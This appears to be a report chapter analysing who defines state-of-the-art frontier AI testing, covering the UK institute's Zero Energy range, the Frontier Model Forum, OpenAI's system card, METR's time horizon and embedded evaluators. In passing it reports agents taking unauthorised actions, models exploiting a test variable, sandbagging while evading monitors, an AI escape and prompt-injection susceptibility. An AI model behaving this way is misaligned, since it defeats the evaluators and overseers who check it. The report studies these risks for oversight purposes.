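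The institute concluded that its results support the rating. The results are mainly relevant to the second definition, and they support novelty most strongly, because the designers had not built in a route for the models to find and the institute saw both models do original security research, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The evidence for "from start to finish" is weaker because the configuration error let the models skip some of the work of getting in. It is also debatable whether the target counts as hardened, since it followed good defensive practice but nobody was defending it.

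This was an easy test of the institute's authority, because the institute agreed with a rating OpenAI had already given its own model. A company gains little by exaggerating how dangerous its product is, so few people had reason to dispute the finding. A better test would be for the institute to find a danger the company had denied. The company would then have to change its rating or explain publicly why the institute was wrong.

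The UK's own cybersecurity agency took the finding seriously. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. But the agency had reviewed the test's design, so its reaction is weaker evidence of authority than a foreign agency's would be.

### Why the British institute didn't get Mythos 5.1

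The institute hopes to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but it needs their permission. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. According to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times report, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

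Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. The closest it came was a sentence in its launch announcement, quoted by Jones, saying that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. That suggests American policy played a part, but the announcement doesn't mention the institute or any order to exclude it.

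The US government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, when a directive suspended access to the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web reported at the time that Britain asked Washington for an exemption and didn't get one. The government later reversed course. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that regulators and officials need information about what such models can do. After this, a company might well avoid sending its most permissive model abroad, even without an order.

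The institute could still examine a version of the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. But Fable 5.1's safeguards block much of the hacking and biology work in a capability test, so a tester with only the public version would mostly measure the safeguards.

Later events don't show a settled policy. In late September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not receive new models from either company, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. But in November OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before release. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government body outside the US to receive it for testing, and it published its findings six days later,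 according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). So the institute can work faster than any other body considered so far, as long as a company gives it access to the model.

The institute's dependence on goodwill threatens its independence. It meets most of the Code's definition of an independent external party, because no AI company funds or manages it. But a company that dislikes its findings can refuse it access to the next model. In August the institute's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab, and within weeks Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement. Nothing suggests that the two events are connected. Still, staff who know that access is voluntary have a reason to soften a harsh report, and outsiders couldn't tell if they did.

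Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls the institute's access "a system of patronage" that depends on the goodwill of American companies. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks a British strategy shouldn't rely on the institute for more than about two years, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If McBride is right, a British law would help less than Newton-Rex expects, because a company could comply by not selling its newest model in Britain.

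The EU market is larger and the Commission already has the legal power to demand access. If Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could ask for the underlying model with its safeguards removed. When EU bodies have relied on cooperation, getting access has been no easier. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1.

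### New governments and new mandates

The British institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, but in February 2025 the government changed its mission and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) described the new mission as part of an effort to align British policy with President Trump's. The government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services, which makes it both a tester and a prospective user of the company's models.

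The narrower remit leaves a gap for the EU, because the AI Office also has to police violations of fundamental rights.

The American institute changed more. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, and in June the Department of Commerce renamed the institute CAISI. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a description that could easily apply to the EU's AI Act. If CAISI reported that an expensive elicitation method was unnecessary, European officials would have to ask whether its scientists had reached that conclusion from the evidence or because of the institute's mandate.

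CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how hard it can be to separate measurement from politics. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, and that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The Secretary of Commerce presented the report as proof of American dominance. The politics don't make the measurements wrong, and because DeepSeek had published its models' weights, sceptics could test the same models themselves, which they can't do with American models whose weights are secret.

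Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, despite requests from groups on the left and right. British officials fear that only the US government will get to review frontier models. Results produced under unpublished rules would be of little use for publicly establishing the state of the art.

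### The international network and its joint tests

An agreement among many institutes would be harder to dismiss as one country's politics. The institutes already have a network, which the Code mentions under its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The AI Office represents the EU in the network, so it can learn how the other members test without adopting their conclusions.

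The network has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn how to test together. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts that were not in a given text, and its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. The second, led by Singapore and Japan, tested models' safeguards in ten languages. In such tests, the translation of a question or a marker's judgement can shift a score.

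The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the cybersecurity strand, in which the AI Office took part. The exercise's organisers were more interested in problems of method than in ranking the models. Testing agents made those problems worse, because the results depend on the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed, as well as the wording of the task.

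The exercises are a good way to discover which settings matter. If three institutes run the same test and get different scores, they can compare their set-ups to explain the difference. That would have been a better way to handle ARC-AGI-3 than an argument between a company and the benchmark's owner. But the network cannot bind its members. Even if they agreed on a common harness for hacking tests, the AI Office would still have to decide whether the Code required it.

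The ten members differ widely in budget and access to models, so a common evaluation harness might suit the least equipped member rather than the most demanding one. An agreement that all ten could carry out might help compare results but fall well short of the state of the art.

### A British finding in an EU case

If the Commission cited Zero Energy to accuse a provider of using a hacking test that was too easy, the provider would ask why a British ministry's experiment should matter in EU law. Although the institute has no authority there, the Commission should answer that the institute's finding is evidence of where the forefront of testing lies, and that the Code doesn't limit that forefront to Europe.

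EU courts already treat evidence this way. In *Dalmine* (2004), a steel-tube cartel case, the Court of First Instance held that the only relevant criterion for assessing evidence is its reliability. Judges consider who produced a document, in what circumstances and for whom, and whether it seems sound. The Danish experiment that helped the Council in *Pfizer* wasn't binding either.

Zero Energy would do fairly well on these criteria. Its authors had no financial stake in OpenAI, outside specialists had checked the design, and the institute published its own mistake. The provider would object to the configuration error and the absence of defenders, both of which affect what the result implies about real companies. They matter less to the Commission's argument, which would be that easier tests with a planted route are too easy for models that can solve this range.

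A British finding that a model was harmless should count for much less than a finding that it was dangerous. The testers might have spent only four days on it, used a low token limit or tested a public version with many safeguards. The Commission would have to know how hard they had tried to find harm before it could rely on the result, and it might need logs that it couldn't order a foreign government to hand over.

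The provider is also entitled to answer the evidence against it, which would be difficult if it could see only the published report. The Commission could ask the institute to share the logs, or use its powers under Article 92 to run a similar test itself. If it ran its own test, the Commission could use the results to defend its decision in court even if the British government refused to cooperate.

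Timing and availability would still limit what the Commission could demand. A provider that finished its tests in October couldn't have known about a result published in December, and no provider can be faulted for not using a network someone else owns. But the institute has published the idea behind Zero Energy, and companies that can train frontier models can afford security engineers. By the summer of 2027, they will have had longer than the institute needed to build a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in.

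## The Frontier Model Forum and the AI developers

The British institute had four working days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, while OpenAI's staff can test a model for as long as they work on it. Developers also discuss testing with each other, mostly through a joint association, the Frontier Model Forum. What they agree on has some legal weight because the Code defines best practice as what providers accept, but it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

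### Six members and a small budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit in the US tax category for trade associations. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that members' fees fund the Forum, that the Forum doesn't lobby, and that a board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. New members need the resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute.

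The Frontier Model Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). That is less than a twentieth of the British institute's budget. Four of the six board members have job titles in policy or public affairs. The Forum's technical content comes from working groups, where the companies' specialists meet outside experts.

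The Forum's membership also doesn't match the companies that signed the Code. Meta, a Forum member, refused to sign in 2025, while xAI, which wasn't a member, signed the safety and security chapter. So even unanimous agreement within the Forum wouldn't prove that a practice is "accepted amongst providers", as the Code's definition requires.

The Forum's most concrete contribution to testing may be the money it has helped distribute. Its four founders and several philanthropists set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions by the non-profit SecureBio on troubleshooting virus experiments. OpenAI now uses those questions to assess how dangerous its models are.

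### Could a regulator enforce the Forum's advice?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to July 2026. Several of the briefs are meant to establish a common vocabulary, because current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology", according to the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A companion brief sorts biological tests by study design and by subject. Another sets out three reporting tiers for biological results: what companies should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves.

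This vocabulary is useful because a regulator comparing two virology tests needs to know whether both are quizzes or one is a laboratory study. But the regulator can't use it to decide which test is good enough.

The best source of advice on method is the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024. A provider could follow every recommendation in this brief and still measure hacking ability with a harness that discards the model's reasoning, so the brief would not help the AI Office challenge that choice. It advises testers to use several kinds of prompts for each task, because small changes in wording can move a score a lot, but it doesn't say how many to use or how much variation should worry the tester. It tells testers to "consider" measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what a web search already offers, so a provider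 that considered this and decided against it has followed the advice. It recommends domain expertise but, unlike Appendix 3.4 of the Code, doesn't describe who has it. It gives no advice on memory, computing time or the number of attempts.

One recommendation that would work as a rule is that testers evaluate both the underlying model and the product with its safeguards. An official could ask for both sets of results, and a provider with only one would clearly have failed to comply.

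The Forum presented the brief as preliminary thinking and never meant it as a legal test. Its later reports are longer but leave companies similar discretion. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate", while the Code requires them except in defined cases.

The Forum's newest text, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, comes closer to something a regulator could apply. It describes a method for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and to use. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, as they must if a regulator is to rely on the scale. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026.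 But the framework rates failures of safeguards, and the Forum has published nothing as definite on how to measure what a model can do without safeguards.

### What developers see first

The case for letting the industry decide is much stronger when judged by its members' work in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, describes several pieces of work that outsiders would have struggled to do.

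In one test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but OpenAI had not told the model this. When OpenAI staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had worked it out from a variable in the test software whose name contained "single_true". An outsider who received only the scores would not have known. OpenAI has retired the test.

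Another example is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. So OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended, and reported the results in early September. No standards body could work that fast, and a safety institute could only if it received the model in time.

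Developers can also run very long tests. OpenAI's experts had the model try to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 copies working under it and a rule that the experts could not give it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

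These examples show that the company is very good at finding flaws in tests when it looks. They are weaker evidence that it will always look, or publish what it finds. A safety team has reason to investigate a score that seems too high, because it is embarrassing, but can accept a reassuringly low one without anybody reading the transcripts.

### Developers' elicitation since 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published reports with Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their elicitation methods. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute entered "Not Mentioned". The comparison shows that there was no common practice for a regulator to cite. It doesn't prove that any of the five broke a promise, because a company may do things that it doesn't report, and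 several of them had not signed the Code.

Even the three companies that reported their methods allowed different numbers of attempts. Anthropic gave its model five attempts at questions in a long virology test, OpenAI gave its model 12 at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its hacking tests. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, and the tester counts the task as solved if any attempt works. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23% with five attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. A company could choose any of these numbers and truthfully report that it had allowed repeated attempts.

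The institute also noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 listed techniques without specifying which tests they applied to. The GPT-6 Astra report is clearer. For many of its hacking tests, OpenAI states the number of attempts, the time or token limits, and the tools available. For the most dangerous biological skills, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained not to refuse. SecureBio also tested such a version.

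OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound, and accepts that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out abilities its tests missed. This caveat is honest, but any developer could make it after any amount of effort. Neither the report nor Appendix 3.2 gives a rule for when OpenAI stops trying to bring out more abilities.

### Sixteen questions the model wouldn't answer

Martino Lena used OpenAI's treatment of refusals as an example of a value judgement that reads like a method. This treatment has a measurable effect, which is clearest in a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the laboratory know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. OpenAI's warning threshold on this test is 80%, the score that experts reach when their most common answer to each question is used as the group's answer.

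GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% (38 of 60 questions). When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90% (54 questions). The result therefore depends on what one assumes about those 16 refusals and evasive answers.

| Treatment of the 16 questions | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 63% | Below |
| Assume the model would have guessed among the four options | 70% | Below |
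| Leave them out | About 86% | Above |
| Count them as successes | 90% | Above |

OpenAI published the 63% and 90% figures, and the other two follow from the number of questions. SecureBio leaves refusals out when it scores its own tests, so the safety report contains two conventions for handling refusals. To reach the threshold, the model would have had to know the answers to 10 of the 16, and nobody can tell from the refusals whether it did.

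Counting refusals as successes risks overstating a model's danger in order to avoid understating it. When a developer is deciding whether to add protections, restricting a harmless model usually harms the public less than missing a danger, and the company bears most of the burden of an unnecessary restriction. Here the choice changed the result of one test but not the overall rating. GPT-6 Astra passed two of the other three tests at this level without any adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as a high biological risk.

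However, the convention works less well as safety training improves. A model that refused every question would score 100% whatever it knew. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and that this explains most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the report, largely agrees.

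Counting refusals as successes can make a model look more capable than it is. That would be cautious when a developer compares the model with a danger threshold, but it can be lax when a signatory compares a new model with a safe reference model to skip some of the work the Code requires. If the reference model refuses a lot, its inflated score can make the comparison easier for the new model to pass.

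A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained not to refuse. OpenAI had one, but its published scores for the tacit-knowledge test come from the ordinary model with the adjustment. One drawback of the helpful-only version is that training a model not to refuse can change its other abilities. Compared with the ordinary model, it scored lower on one protein test (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly higher on a test of how coronaviruses enter cells. The best available practice seems to be to run both versions and take the higher score, as OpenAI did for its most serious biological category. A regulator could reasonably ask why OpenAI didn't do the same for the tacit-knowledge test.

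### The tugs without radios

If developers' practice decided what the state of the art is, an argument with three premises would make the legal duty almost empty:

1. A provider meets the Code's requirement if its evaluations are at least state of the art.
2. The state of the art is whatever developers currently do.
3. A provider that copies the other developers does what developers currently do.

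A provider that tests its models the way the others do therefore can't fall short, however poor those tests are. If every company gave its model five attempts at a task when 50 would reveal a dangerous skill, all of them would comply.

The second premise is the weak one, and the Code's wording contradicts it. But the AI Office could still end up applying it in practice. If the Office can compare a provider's report only with other providers' reports, it will tend to treat the typical one as adequate.

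A defender of the industry could instead define the state of the art as what the best developer does. That would be an improvement, because a company that copied the average could then fall short. But the leader would still set its own standard, and nobody could hold other developers to a method the leader keeps secret. This definition would also give the leader a reason for secrecy, since publishing a better test would raise the legal minimum for everyone, including itself.

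American judges rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. The tugs' owner argued that the industry hadn't generally adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so the courts must have the final say on what care requires.

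Hand also observed that there was no real custom, because some tugs carried radios and others didn't. He thought the court could conclude that the owners who had considered radios necessary were right and the others too slack. This reasoning applies well to how developers elicit their models' capabilities. When three companies report their methods and five don't, or when one developer tests a version of its model without refusals and another tests only the public version, a regulator can ask which practice catches more danger without undue burden, even if the industry has reached no consensus.

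The ruling has no force in the EU, and it concerned a device that was cheap, reliable and already on sale. Developers can reply that an outsider with less knowledge will demand tests that nobody can perform, or that do more harm than good. A later American case gives them some support. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State cited Hand and held two eye doctors liable for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test patients under 40. The judges had seen only a patient whom the test would have helped, but critics pointed out that the disease is so rare at that age that routine testing would produce many false alarms for every case it found.

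If the AI Office read the Code's rule on deception during tests as requiring developers to prove that a model isn't underperforming on purpose, none could currently comply. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade the company's monitors when told to do badly on a test without being caught.

Developers should have a strong say in what is feasible, but they should have to support their claims with evidence. A provider that calls a test impossible or too expensive can show what it tried, how long that took and what it cost. The claim fails if a competitor of similar size routinely runs the test.

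### Industry consensus in American law

California law gives agreement among developers a modest formal role. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

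SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to those practices but not to adopt any particular one, and it doesn't name a body that decides when a consensus exists. The Forum's publications are obvious candidates for consensus practices. A developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promised in its framework to follow the Forum's advice would therefore make that advice enforceable, although advice to "consider" something is very hard to violate.

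California may soon ask more of AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes proposals from November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies.

Since 1996, federal law has required agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. Under government guidance, such a body should be open to interested parties, balance their interests and offer appeals. The Forum would have trouble meeting those criteria because its board represents only its member companies.

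Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's founders, are now planning a stronger body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI confirmed this work. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

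The companies are modeling their Authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA gets its power from the government. The law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and the US securities regulator approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The companies first wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea after a draft White House order failed to win enough support. Without that oversight, the Authority could coordinate its members but not bind any that chose to leave.

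Its membership is also unsettled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) reports, citing The Information, that the first assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would become a barrier to entry for these competitors.

### When competitors agree on a test

Competition law limits what any of these bodies can do. American and EU law both forbid agreements between competitors that unduly restrict competition, and the companies that know most about testing frontier models are competitors. Joint standards are often lawful, though. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, they normally raise no concern if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A closed group of companies doesn't automatically break the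 law, but it can't rely on that assurance.

A case about diesel cars shows the danger for developers. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. The two companies and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the others, had jointly developed systems for cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to compete on cleaning them better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

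Developers could probably agree on a common log format or a shared harness, as with the filler neck. An agreement that five attempts are enough, and that nobody will advertise a more thorough test, would be much more like the agreement on exhaust gases. An agreement to hold back any model that fails a test is harder to classify, because it might protect the public but also limits what the companies sell.

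This risk became concrete on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued four AI developers, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders entered into an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. They will need evidence of an actual agreement, because under American law similar actions or statements by competitors aren't enough. Even if the case fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep joint documents vague. That could partly explain the Forum's cautious wording, although nothing in its publications confirms it.

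Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would protect companies when they share information about threats. The bill would help them warn each other about a new jailbreak, but it wouldn't clearly cover an agreement on how thoroughly to test a model before release. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

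In Europe, the AI Office could remove much of the competition-law risk by setting the requirement itself. Companies aren't liable for conduct that the law leaves them no choice about, but encouragement from officials is no defence. Developers who agreed on a common hacking test at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce would still have to consider competition law, even with the Office chairing.

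## Independent evaluators

Developers run the most thorough tests of their own models, but they decide how much of the results to publish. Independent evaluators, which are not part of a provider or a government, can check those results. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires such a check in most cases, though the provider chooses who does it.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR, a Californian non-profit founded by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free.

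Apollo Research in London looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Unlike METR, it charges developers. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for the market rate but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

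Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI models behave and what happens inside them. Its leaders were among more than 100 people who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. The Forum works on common terms for outside evaluations. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio were early adopters of its standard, AEF-1.

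### METR's time horizon

In March 2025 METR introduced a measure of AI agents' abilities called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That doesn't mean GPT-5 can work alone for that long, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

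The measure rests on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

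p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

METR also had to choose a harness. It picks one for each model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the model on a larger, separate set. Its staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks. This addresses the ARC-AGI-3 problem well because each model gets a harness that suits it, but METR can't tune the harness to the tasks it scores. However, two models' scores may partly reflect how well METR adapted each harness.

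No law or regulator required the time horizon, but others have adopted it. OpenAI published METR's estimate in its safety report on GPT-5 in August 2025. That December, the British AI Security Institute used the same unit, human working time, to describe models' progress in hacking. Forecasters and journalists use METR's chart to summarize AI progress in general. METR gained this authority to coordinate by publishing a number that nontechnical readers could understand.

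The measure is more popular than its precision justifies. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, objects that people draw conclusions about AI timelines, the race between the US and China, and research priorities from just 14 samples. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but got a horizon of only 59 minutes, because failing every task between two and four hours lowered the whole curve.

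By early 2026 the best models were close to the top of the scale. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

In March, METR (2026) examined how much its own choices affected the results. It had just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter. Several other reasonable changes would also have lowered them.

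| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Frontier models fall by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |

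Under this method, failing easy tasks can also lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

According to METR, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Models have improved a lot since then. The current measure can show that the models that most concern a regulator are beyond its scale, but not by how much.

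Extending the scale is expensive because people have to do the tasks first. Suppose METR paid three experts $100 an hour to complete a 100-hour task. That task would cost $30,000, and 50 such tasks would cost $1.5 million. METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

If a provider now cited a time horizon to show its model had limited autonomy, it would be using the measure where METR doesn't trust it. The AI Office could reject that evidence immediately, because the method isn't in a harmonised standard.

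### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing would not have caught the escape that led to the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Evaluators who see only the finished model also can't check whether the company's monitoring works, and the model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

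The proposed remedy is embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider for an extended period. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea, and Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to it immediately.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team has six people. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited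 it.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as six people for four months.

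The Evaluator Forum's letter provides a yardstick for these terms, with five minimum conditions.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence: no ownership, no other significant business, no pay that depends on findings | Takes no company money but uses free model access | Generally charges for its work, but never according to the result |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture | OpenAI also has agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
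| Open publication, with time-limited redactions on listed grounds | No veto; METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they mattered | OpenAI may redact and request delays; Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Donors pay METR, but its access depends on Anthropic | The pilot ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to more |
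| The access of a highly privileged employee | "Employee-like" | Scoped |

Both arrangements come closest to what the letter calls for in their transparency about their own limits. They fall furthest short on protection from retaliation, since neither evaluator has a right to remain in its arrangement.

METR's first weeks at Anthropic also showed how much a redaction clause can remove from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

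That may be a good reason, and the Evaluator Forum's letter accepts intellectual property as a ground for redaction. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and listed what it couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. The public can learn something about Anthropic from the report, but it does little to establish a method, because other specialists can't judge how well METR interpreted the evidence without seeing it. Redactions needn't be this heavy. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

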